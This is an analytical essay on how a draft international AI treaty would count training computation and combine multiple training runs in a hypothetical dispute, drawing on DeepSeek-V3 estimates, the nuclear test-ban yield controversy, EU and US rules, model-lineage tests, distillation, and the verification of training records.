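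Developers also abandon some runs, and others crash, losing the work done since the last checkpoint. Erben and colleagues would ignore discarded branches, and the Commission excludes failed experiments whose only contribution was what people learned from them. The MIRI draft has no such exclusion. An abandoned run needs its own approval if its own total is above 10²² FLOP, whether or not a tribunal would add that total to the run that replaced it. Work lost in a crash presumably counts toward the run that crashed.

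Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, also uses computation to generate the answers that software then scores. Generating them takes about two operations per weight for each token. If fewer than a third of the answers are used for training, generating all of them takes more computation than the training that follows.

The MIRI draft presumably counts these answers as part of the run. The Commission also counts text that a developer generated beforehand, including samples it threw away, unless the text is publicly accessible. If a model wrote 100 samples and the developer kept ten, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues had leaned towards excluding such text, partly because an auditor can hardly tell from a dataset which model wrote it. Under the Commission's rule, the total would include the 2×10²³ FLOP that the respondent used to generate text with its older model.

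### The argument over DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually detailed account of one run in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It reported that training took 2.788 million chip hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s but have slower connections between chips. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours. DeepSeek estimated that the whole training cost $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip hour.

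The low price caused an uproar in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) called the $6 million figure wrong, but it was adding up the cost of running an AI company, including hardware, staff and experiments. DeepSeek had counted the rent for the official training of one model and had said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, shared with the hedge fund it came from, and put its spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. They offered no evidence that the run itself had taken more chip hours than DeepSeek reported.

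Two outside publications checked the run's computation. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, applies the standard formula to 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens and gets about 3×10²⁴ FLOP (3.3×10²⁴ before rounding). That implies a utilisation of about 23 per cent for the reported chip hours, which Epoch AI found rather low, and it saw no evidence of underreporting. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a separate set of formulas and predicts 2.9×10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours.

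DeepSeek's own paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), then gave utilisation figures of 43.7 and 38.9 per cent, nearly double Epoch AI's. Most of the gap comes from the chip speed used as the denominator. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit format, and Epoch AI divided by the chip's 8-bit speed. The paper's figures use the 16-bit speed, which is about half as high.

DeepSeek's two figures differ in how they count the computation for attention. A model that predicts the next token only needs to compare each token with earlier ones, which is about half of all pairs. The lower figure counts that half, and the higher one counts every pair, including those that efficient software skips. In absolute terms, DeepSeek put the speed at 385 or 432 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Multiplying by the pre-training hours gives 3.7×10²⁴ or 4.1×10²⁴ FLOP.

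Honest estimates for V3 range from 2.9×10²⁴ to 4.1×10²⁴, a spread of about 40 per cent. Even the lowest is nearly three times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, so a tribunal could have found a breach without choosing among them. If the limit had been 3.5×10²⁴, the ruling would have depended on which convention the tribunal used to count the computation for attention.

Another weakness of these checks is that they rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens, which outsiders cannot count as they can V3's published weights. A company that reported half its true token count and half its true chip hours would show the same utilisation and pass the same test. The model's quality would not reveal the false figures either. Epoch AI points out that Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computation as V3 and performs much worse, and attributes this to V3's better algorithms.

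Outsiders estimated R1's reinforcement learning less accurately. Epoch AI assumed about 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, averaging 4,000 tokens an answer. It counted eight operations per active weight for each token, half of them for generating the answers, which gave a total of 6.1×10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's paper on R1 had not given the number of questions or answers, so Epoch AI took both from the company's earlier work and warned that its result might be double the true figure. It estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later disclosed a cost of $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. An outside estimate of post-training can therefore be wrong by a factor of three even when the analyst is competent and the developer has published many details.

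### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the 1980s arguing over the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield, or explosive force, of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but from 1976 both governments said they were observing the limit.

American analysts could not visit Soviet tests, so they estimated yields from seismographs in other countries. An underground explosion sends some waves down through the earth's mantle and others along its surface. Analysts measured the strength of the deep waves as a magnitude, on a logarithmic scale like the one for earthquakes, and converted it with a formula of this kind:

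magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

Analysts must estimate the constants a and b from explosions whose yield they already know. The Americans mostly used their own tests in Nevada. With b at about 0.75, an error of 0.3 in a changes the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5.

The mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the deep waves' energy. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies above colder rock that lets more of that energy through. A Soviet explosion therefore produced stronger signals at distant stations than an American one of the same yield, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield.

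From 1984 the Reagan administration charged that several Soviet tests were likely violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treats the violations as established and criticizes the treaty for lacking verification guarantees. Many seismologists instead blamed the formula used to estimate yields. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that analysts had failed to allow properly for differences between the test sites, which had led to false accusations of cheating.

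Surface waves depend much less on the mantle, so seismologists used them to check and correct the formula for Kazakhstan. The seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 then had nearly identical estimated yields, all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the government tested up to the limit and stopped there. The CIA changed its own method in 1986 because it had been overestimating Soviet yields. Two years later, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cited statistical studies that found the Soviet tests consistent with compliance.

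The administration had a better case about the imprecision of yield estimates than about cheating. American officials put the uncertainty of remote estimates at a factor of two, so a test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been anything from 75 to 300. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, also describes remote seismology as too inaccurate for effective verification. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper of the time, says that explosions of this size were easy to detect and identify, but that estimating their yield had been "remarkably contentious".

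The administration wanted to measure yield at the test site with CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, an instrument records how fast it shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock. The mantle doesn't affect this measurement, but foreign technicians have to work next to a nuclear weapon shortly before it explodes. Supporters of a complete test ban suspected that the administration insisted on CORRTEX partly to delay talks about a ban.

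In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site. In these Joint Verification Experiments, the Americans got a direct measurement in Kazakhstan to check their seismic estimates against. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) attributes the treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test, to the experiments' success. A new protocol provided for both seismic and on-site measurement.

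The original treaty's 1974 protocol included a remedy. It required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct test area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was to happen only after ratification, and American critics opposed ratification because the United States could not measure Soviet yields well enough.

### How much error a limit can tolerate

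The test-ban dispute involved both random error and bias. Averaging over many explosions reduces random error but not bias, which can make a state that always stays just below the limit appear to break it repeatedly. Wrong assumptions about utilisation or attention would bias a FLOP count in the same way. Inspectors could calibrate their estimates by running a job of known size on the respondent's chips, but this would help only if the job used the same software and a similar model, because utilisation depends on both.

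The parties to a treaty can also agree on how much excess to tolerate. Nuclear engineers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The European Commission accepts estimates of training computation that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent, and requires the developer to document its method and assumptions. The Commission can accept this margin because crossing its threshold brings additional duties, and because developers often have to make the estimate before training is complete.

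The MIRI draft allows no margin of error. A state must submit an estimate of a run's FLOP before the run starts, but the ban applies to any run "exceeding" the limit. If an honest estimate turns out to be too low, the state must report the run, halt it if it is still going, and get the technical body's approval to resume. Article IV does not specify whether taking these steps excuses the excess. Applying the Commission's 30 per cent margin to the invented dispute shows which charges depend on precise measurement.

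| Computation | Reported or alleged FLOP | Range with a 30% error | Relevant number in the MIRI draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run | 7×10²³ | 4.9×10²³ to 9.1×10²³ | 10²⁴ | Below throughout |
| All five as one run | 1.02×10²⁴ | 7.1×10²³ to 1.33×10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Uncertain |
| One later run | 8×10²² | 5.6×10²² to 1.04×10²³ | 10²³ | Almost certainly below |
| Four later runs as one | 3.2×10²³ | 2.2×10²³ to 4.2×10²³ | 10²³ | Above throughout |
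| Alleged sixth run | 5×10²² | 3.5×10²² to 6.5×10²² | 10²² (reporting) | Above throughout |

If such a margin means that a tribunal finds a breach only above 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP, states will treat that as the real limit, so the drafters would have to set the official limit lower to keep the protection they wanted. How much lower is partly a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government would accept, not a seismologist's estimate, and Daley expects limits on AI computation to raise the same problem. He also warns that more assurance can expose more secrets, which is true of FLOP counts because the more precise method requires knowing the model's design and the size of its dataset.

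In the invented dispute, the respondent has already had to show its code and data to the inspectors. An expert can run profiling software on the code to count the operations per token quite closely, and the training logs give the number of tokens. If the logs are accurate, the remaining error may be a few per cent. That error is still too large to prove an excess of two per cent unless the parties also agree on what to count. The complainant should lose the charge that all five runs together passed 10²⁴ operations if the charge rests on chip time and an assumed utilisation.

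The code could also weaken the respondent's case. If the respondent's reported figures left out recalculated intermediate results, and the software recalculated all of them, the true totals under the draft's wording are a third higher. The five runs together would then have used 1.36×10²⁴ FLOP, which the chips could have performed in 29.1 days at a utilisation of 53 per cent. Each later run would have used about 1.07×10²³ FLOP, and any that was post-training would have broken the limit by itself. The tribunal should therefore have its experts check the code for recalculation before it hears arguments about combining the runs.

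## When several runs count as one

Each of the respondent's five runs complies with the MIRI draft on its own, so the complaint can succeed only if the tribunal counts some of them as one. The treaty's wording must allow this, and the complainant must show that the later runs built on the earlier ones.

### What the MIRI draft adds together

Article IV limits "any training run" and any post-training run, not the training of a model as a whole. Scher and colleagues included no clause that counts several runs as one. Article V does forbid a state to break up a cluster of chips, or to rotate small stockpiles among sites, to escape monitoring. The respondent's lawyers would point out that the drafters knew how to prohibit splitting and did so only for chips.

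Adding the four later runs together would put the respondent at more than three times the post-training limit, which it would have passed a quarter of the way through the second of those four. Adding all five runs together gives an excess of only two per cent, which is less than the likely measurement error.

The complainant's best textual argument comes from the definition of a training run as "any computational process" that optimises an AI's parameters. The examples in Article II include curriculum training, in which a developer feeds the model material in planned stages, and large automated searches for better settings. Either can involve dozens of separate jobs, so a single process can include many jobs, and pausing it or renaming the model does not obviously start a new process.

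This argument works better for the four later runs than for all five. Article II ends pre-training where adaptation to a task or subject begins, and treats what follows as a separate run even if the developer planned both from the start. To add all five together, the complainant would have to show that the later runs continued training on the same general data and so were not post-training. The respondent's claim that the model is for medicine suggests instead that the later runs adapted it to a subject, in which case the lower limit would apply to them.

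General international law doesn't fill the gap. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies such rules, a series of acts can amount to a single breach only if the obligation defines the series as wrongful "in aggregate". The prohibitions of genocide and apartheid do this, but the MIRI draft doesn't define any series of training runs that way.

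The complainant could also rely on the duty to perform treaties in good faith. A state that planned one large run and split it to stay under a limit has arguably broken that duty, but the complainant would need evidence of the plan, such as an internal schedule or a budget for the whole project. It would also have to explain why the inspectors consented. The draft's list of what a state must report before a run does not mention the starting weights, but training code normally names the file that contains them. Inspectors who saw from the code that each run continued the last could hardly complain later of concealment, unless the respondent had disguised the file.

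### Whether the lower limit covers new models

The charge about the four later runs holds only if the post-training limit applies to new models, although Scher and colleagues wrote it with older ones in mind. Article II supports the complainant, because it provides that "in addition" any training of a pre-agreement model counts as post-training. That clause would be unnecessary if the general definition covered only old models.

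The respondent would have a stronger argument than the notes alone if it also argued that the agreement's ordinary meaning leads to an unreasonable result. A state could lawfully use 9×10²³ FLOP on a single pre-training run, but it would break the agreement if it used 7×10²³ on pre-training and the other 2×10²³ on post-training. The Vienna Convention lets a tribunal turn to drafting history when the ordinary meaning leads to a "manifestly absurd or unreasonable" result, and the notes would then help the respondent.

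But the result isn't clearly absurd. Post-training can add a great deal of ability with comparatively little computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 with less than a fifth of the computation it had used to train V3. Scher and colleagues warn that innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning would threaten the agreement. A tribunal would probably apply the text as written. If it did not, the four later runs would come under the 10²⁴ limit, and even their combined total would be lawful.

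### Laws that count by model

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act count computation by model, so splitting the training into several runs doesn't lower the total. The Commission concedes that distillation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything a company does to a model after the large pre-training run starts, or has others do on its behalf, as development of the same model. The company must keep counting after release and notify the Commission within two weeks if the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

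Under this rule, it matters which weights each of the respondent's runs started from. If each of the four later runs started from the weights produced by the run before it, the last model contains the results of all five runs, or 1.02×10²⁴ FLOP of training. If all four instead started from the pre-trained weights, there are four finished models, each the result of 7.8×10²³ FLOP of training. The guidelines would arguably still treat the four as versions of one model because a single company developed them all, though the company could dispute this.

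A developer can also combine models that it trained side by side. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues showed in *Model soups* (2022) that averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same original often produces a more accurate model. Averaging four models of 35 billion weights each takes a chip less than a second of arithmetic. This may not count as a training run under the MIRI draft, because averaging does not search for better weights or learn from data. The Commission adds up the computation used to produce all the weights that a developer merges. The MIRI draft has no such rule, so a state could train four branches separately and merge them without any run coming near 10²⁴.

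The European Commission is more lenient when another company modifies the model. That company takes on the duties of a provider, the AI Act's term for the company responsible for a model, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers will exceed the cutoff only in exceptional circumstances.

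If an unrelated company had carried out the four later runs, each would have been far below the threshold of 2.3×10²³ FLOP, a third of the respondent's pre-training run, but all four together would have been well above it. The guidelines do not specify whether to add up an outsider's successive modifications. This leniency is reasonable in product regulation, which aims to spare small firms and still holds the original developer to its duties. In an arms-control treaty, it would encourage a state to pass a model from one company to the next. The MIRI draft avoids that particular problem because a state is responsible for every entity in its jurisdiction.

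The Commission's interpretation does not bind courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, and the Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules only since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California's SB 53 also counts later training together with the original run. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 and copied California's definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The bill text published by the New York State Senate applies the rule to a developer's changes to "a preceding foundation model" and does not require the developer to have trained that model.

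If a small company fine-tunes somebody else's very large model, under a literal reading the original run counts together with the company's own work, which makes the result a frontier model. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the same text defines as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. The small company therefore seems to be exempt. Neither state sets a time limit, so ten years of updates by one developer would count toward the same total.

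New York's original act, signed in December 2025, also covered distillation. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a model counted as a frontier model if a developer had trained it by "knowledge distillation" from another frontier model, at a computing cost above $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The March amendment removed this clause, and the law that takes effect in January 2027 counts only computation.

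The removed clause would have been little use in a treaty with the MIRI draft's numbers. At $2 per chip hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, more than three times the draft's limit for any training run. The respondent's five runs would have cost about $1.4 million. A drafter who borrowed the idea would have to lower the $5 million figure and decide what to do if the older model was smaller.

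| Rule | Later training by the same developer | Later training by an outsider | Training on another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | A separate run with a lower limit | A separate run with a lower limit | No computation added |
| European Commission | Added to the model's total | New duties above a third of the original computation | Adds the cost of generating the text, unless it is public |
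| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Added to the model's total | Duties apparently only for someone who used 10²⁶ operations | No specific rule |
| Original RAISE Act | Not addressed by the distillation clause | Not addressed by the distillation clause | Covered if the other model was a frontier model and the cost exceeded $5 million |

### Bicycles assembled in Europe

Trade lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. An anti-dumping duty is an extra tariff on goods that foreign producers sell at unfairly low prices. A bicycle producer can try to avoid the duty by shipping frames, forks and wheels and having them assembled inside the market. The EU put a duty on Chinese bicycles in 1993, and in 1997 it extended the duty to bicycle parts to prevent this.

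Under Article 13 of the EU's basic anti-dumping regulation, assembly counts as circumvention if it started or grew substantially after the dumping investigation opened, or just before, and if parts from the targeted country make up at least 60 per cent of the value of all the parts. It does not count if the assembler's own work adds more than 25 per cent of the manufacturing cost. The authorities must also find that the operation undermines the effect of the duty and that there is evidence of dumping. More generally, circumvention requires a change in trade that lacks sufficient economic justification apart from the duty.

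A drafter who borrowed these percentages for AI training, with FLOP in place of value, would get the wrong answer. If the respondent's runs followed one another, pre-training supplied 69 per cent of the final model's computation and the four later runs supplied 31 per cent. Each later run adds about a tenth or less and looks like mere assembly on its own, but together the four exceed 25 per cent and qualify for the exception. Trade law exempts an assembler that contributes a large share because the contribution shows it is a genuine manufacturer, whereas a treaty that limits training should become stricter as the later runs contribute more.

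The questions about timing and justification apply better to training runs. A tribunal could compare the respondent's practice before and after the agreement and ask whether the division into runs had a technical purpose. Some division is normal even without a treaty. DeepSeek described four stages of post-training for R1, which alternated between training on selected examples and training by trial and error. Four runs, each at 80 per cent of the limit and under a new model name, would be harder to justify on technical grounds.

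The EU's experience also shows why the rule has to be in the treaty. In 1987 the European Community wrote an earlier version of the test into its own law, though the world trade agreement of the time had no such clause. Japan complained, and in 1990 a panel found that the duties on goods assembled in Europe broke that agreement. A complainant under the MIRI draft would face the same objection if it asked the tribunal to apply an aggregation rule that the parties had never accepted.

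### Testing whether models share weights

Any rule that adds together runs linked by shared weights requires someone to establish which weights each run started from. If the respondent denies that its later models descend from the pre-trained one, experts can compare the models' weights. Article IV helps because it obliges a state to hand over checkpoints of monitored runs when the technical body asks.

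The comparison relies on the arbitrary order of hidden units, the intermediate values a model computes between input and output. If someone shuffles the units within a layer and moves the attached weights along with them, the model gives the same answers as before. Two models that started from different random weights will have unrelated orders. But if one model started from the other's weights, each unit usually still does roughly the same thing as the unit in the same position in the other model.

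*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The test measures how similar two models are, unit by unit, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one. With 999 shuffles, the original order of an unrelated model would score highest by chance only once in a thousand tests. The experts can therefore choose the rate of false accusations in advance.

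Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 published models and correctly identified every related pair. It still worked after developers had trained a copied model on trillions of further tokens, far more than the roughly 380 billion used in each of the respondent's later runs. The guarantee assumes that nobody tampered with the weights. A state could break this assumption by shuffling the units before it handed over the checkpoint, so Zhu and colleagues built another test that first matches up the units of the two models. This test has no exact guarantee, but in their experiments it behaved as if it had one.

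Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, report a method that classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models without a mistake. That is an excellent result, but with only 90 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about three per cent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared only the models' outputs, which is all an outsider has when the weights are secret. On more than 600 fairly small models, 90 to 95 per cent of their positive findings were correct, and they caught 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. A company deciding whether to investigate a licence breach may accept being wrong about one accusation in ten or twenty, but that error rate is a poor basis for finding that a state broke a treaty.

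A positive result can also come from a shared random seed, the number from which software generates a model's starting weights. Developers often start separate runs from the same seed, and the resulting models can look related even though neither inherited the other's training. The training log, if the tribunal could trust it, would help distinguish the two explanations by showing the error at the start of each run. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model with random weights begins with an average error of about 11.5 on the usual logarithmic scale, while a run that continues from a trained model begins at perhaps 2 or 3.

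Even a perfect lineage test cannot settle whether several runs legally count as one. It can show that two models share weights, but not how much computation each run added or whether the respondent planned the runs together.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In 2025, experts' use of a test with an unknown error rate led to a public argument. At the end of June, the Chinese company Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI concluded, in an analysis posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a model by its competitor Alibaba, and had not trained it from scratch.

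HonestAGI measured how widely the weights in each layer's attention component were spread around their average, and compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last in the two models. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences.

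Critics ran the comparison that produced the 0.927 figure on other pairs of models with no known connection and reported correlations above 0.8. Models with similar designs and training methods may develop similar patterns across their layers. HonestAGI had no reliable estimate of how often unrelated models would score above 0.9, so a judge could not use its figure to work out how likely a false accusation was. An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that the team had copied Qwen models, which raised suspicion but did not make the statistic more reliable.

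No neutral body ruled on the matter. The weights of both models were public, so a tribunal could have appointed experts to run a test with a known false-alarm rate. A tribunal should have the two sides agree on the test and the cut-off before anyone sees the result, because a party that can choose among a dozen measures of similarity will usually find one that supports its case.

### Training on another model's answers

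None of these tests on weights will detect distillation. The new model starts from random weights and learns only from text, so its hidden units have no connection with those of the older model. To make R1, for example, DeepSeek first trained a version of V3 by trial and error and had it write out solutions to problems. It then went back to the original V3 and trained that on the solutions along with other examples, so the earlier stage contributed text to the finished model but no weights.

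Evidence of distillation has to come from elsewhere. The company that runs the older model can examine its customer accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such records can show that someone collected a lot of text, but they can't prove that a particular model learned from it.

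A watermark can supply that link. Some developers can slightly bias a model's choice of words in a pattern that software can detect but readers do not notice. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found traces of the pattern in other models trained on watermarked text. With access to the new model's weights, they detected it with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. The method works only if the older model had a watermark. Asking a model who made it provides weak evidence, because the web is full of chatbot transcripts and an innocent developer may have collected some.

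Governments already disagree about distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

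Both sides could be right, because the American accusation is about whether distillation happened and on what scale, while the Chinese reply is about whether it is legitimate. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using it to build competing models. A breach of those terms is a matter between companies. A tribunal could hold a state responsible only under a treaty that covered distillation.

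Counting the computation used to generate the text, as the European Commission does, would miss the kind of distillation that worries US officials. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens and the older model used 100 billion weights per token. Generating all the text would have taken about 6×10²¹ FLOP, below even the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. The text is valuable because of the older model's training, which the Commission expressly excludes. If that training were counted, anyone who trained on the output of a model above the limit would also be over the limit, including people who had picked up the text from the web by accident.

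The technical body could instead use the MIRI draft's list of approved techniques to allow distillation only from approved models. Inspectors would then ask where the text came from, and nobody would need to convert its value into FLOP.

### One run in several countries

A state can also split a run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out one large run, and that a state that wanted to cheat would try this. The legal position is simple if all the sites are in one country. The MIRI draft defines a run by the process, not the building, so the computation at every site counts toward one total.

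If the sites are in three countries, each might host 4×10²³ FLOP of a run that used 1.2×10²⁴. Article IV forbids a state to conduct an excessive run or to permit an entity in its jurisdiction to conduct one. The complainant would argue that each host permitted part of a forbidden run, and each host would answer that the computation on its territory did not exceed the limit. The draft doesn't address this. Under the general rules on state responsibility, states that commit a wrongful act together are each responsible for it, but a state that merely assisted is responsible only if it knew the circumstances of the act.

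The complainant may not be able to bring all three before the tribunal. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, even though Britain and New Zealand had helped administer the island. But the court refuses to decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that has not consented. Drafters could avoid much of this problem by making the state where the developer is based responsible for the whole run, and each host responsible for reporting its own part.

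### What a workable clause needs

An aggregation clause should group runs by the weights they contribute to. The simplest rule would add up all the training behind a finished model, including every run whose weights it inherited and every model the developer merged into it. Renaming a run or a model would not change the total. Two laboratories that independently fine-tuned the same published model would not have their work added together, because neither finished model contains the other's training. The state should also have to report which weights each run started from, with a digital fingerprint of the file, so that inspectors can trace a model's training history as it develops instead of reconstructing it years later.

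A state should answer for all the training under its control that went into a model, whether done by the state, its companies or anyone acting for them, even if the work passed through several firms. A state that takes a model from abroad may be unable to find out how much computation had already gone into it. In that case, a fixed allowance for further training makes more sense. The MIRI draft's post-training limit works this way for older models.

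Weights retain the effects of earlier training, so a clause with a twelve-month window would let a patient state add another 10²³ FLOP of post-training every year. Without a window, routine maintenance would use up the allowance. If the respondent updated its pre-trained model every three months at 5×10²² FLOP, it would reach the post-training limit after six months and the overall limit after eighteen. A permanent count with an exception for small updates approved by the technical body seems better, because it leaves a record of each addition. A window is more useful for deciding whether separate runs belonged to one plan. The respondent's five runs took 29.1 days of computing, so they would fall within any plausible window if carried out back to back.

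When a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, the clause could count the computation the developer used to generate the training text, including any text it discarded. The clause should not copy the Commission's exemption for publicly accessible text unchanged, since a developer could put text it had generated online before training on it. The total should exclude the computation used to train the teacher model, but a separate rule should require the developer to declare the teacher and get approval for it.

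Under such a clause, the totals would match those under Miotti's draft. The respondent would be well over the limit if its runs followed one another. If the four later runs were separate branches that it never merged, each model would be just inside the limit, but too close for anyone to be certain.

Working only from the MIRI draft as written, the tribunal should reject the claim that all five runs were one, unless the later runs just continued the pre-training on the same kind of data. The claim that the four post-training runs were one is stronger. If they followed one another with the same code and the same kind of data, the tribunal could reasonably treat them as one interrupted process, and their total would be far over the limit. The respondent wins this part of the case if they were four branches trained for different tasks, because they would then count as four runs.

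## Whether training records can be trusted

Much of the case so far depends on the respondent's own files, which give the number of training tokens, the utilisation, and the weights from which each later run started. The only evidence for a sixth run is a copy of another such file, which the respondent calls a forgery. For each record, the tribunal has to find out who made it, when, and whether anyone could have changed it since.

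### What a training run leaves behind

Developers keep detailed records of training for their own use, because runs last for weeks and often fail.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | The planned techniques and the operations needed per token | Whether the chips ran this code |
| List of training data | What the model learned from, and how many tokens | Whether the developer used other data too |
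| Loss curve (the model's error over time) | When training began, stopped and restarted | Which model and data produced it |
| Checkpoints | The weights at known moments | What happened in runs that the state did not disclose |
| Scheduler log | Which jobs occupied which chips, and when | What a job computed |
| Bills for power, chips and staff | That somebody paid for a certain amount of activity | What the activity was |

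Article IV of the MIRI draft covers the first, second and fourth of these. The technical body's staff see the code and data under supervision, and a log records who looked at what. The state must also report small changes to the procedure as it makes them and provide checkpoints on request, including the final model. Article IV does not mention scheduler logs or bills, though the technical body may ask for any further documents about a run. It also sets no period for which a state must keep its records, which is a serious omission because a complaint can arrive two months after training ends.

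In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by limiting the share of computing that companies spend on making models more capable. Each company would therefore have to log all its chip time. For a research job, the log would list the owner, chip type, hours, code and datasets, with links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it would list the model, the number of tokens and whether the text was later used in training. That last field would have captured the text that the respondent generated with its older model.

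The Article IV file contains only the runs that a state chose to report, so a secret run does not appear in it. A complete account of chip time would include the hours that run used, and no reported run would explain them. The alleged sixth run would have taken about 35,000 chip-hours, or 5 per cent of the 715,000 that the five reported runs took.

### Fixing a record in time

Software can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash completely, and with a sound method nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. The hash doesn't reveal what is in the file, so a state can give a rival the hash of its model's weights without revealing the weights.

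To authenticate a run this way, the parties would have to follow these steps while it is going on:

1. The developer's software saves a checkpoint at fixed intervals, say every hour, with a list of the data it has used since the last one.
2. It calculates a fingerprint for each file, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until a single one is left. This final fingerprint, called a Merkle root, changes if any of the files changes.
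3. The developer sends the root to a third party, which records the date and keeps it.
4. If a dispute arises, the developer produces the files. An expert recalculates the root and compares it with the one on deposit.

The files also need a chain of custody, which is a record of who held them, when, and what each person did with them. In practice the custodian seals the original and lets the experts work on copies.

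A matching fingerprint proves that a file existed on a certain date and that nobody has altered it since. The file may still be false, because a state can fingerprint an invented log. But the state has to invent the log before it knows what it will be accused of, and it can't correct mistakes later.

The technical body would be the natural place to deposit fingerprints, but the MIRI draft does not require this. Read literally, the draft's ban on inspectors removing data from a training facility would stop them from leaving with even a handwritten copy of a 64-character fingerprint. This problem is easy to fix, because the state itself could send the fingerprint to the technical body.

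### Running part of the training again

Recomputation tests whether a checkpoint came from training. An expert loads one checkpoint, feeds in the recorded data in the recorded order, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. This takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. It also avoids the problem that two legitimate runs with different random starting weights end in different, equally good models.

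In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that a trainer log checkpoints and the data used between them, so that a verifier can check the log by rerunning part of the training. Shavit adapted this to treaties in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) He proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, that developers keep enough records to explain each snapshot, and that governments track chip sales so that nobody can assemble a large unmonitored stock. An inspector who retrieved a snapshot could then demand the training history behind it.

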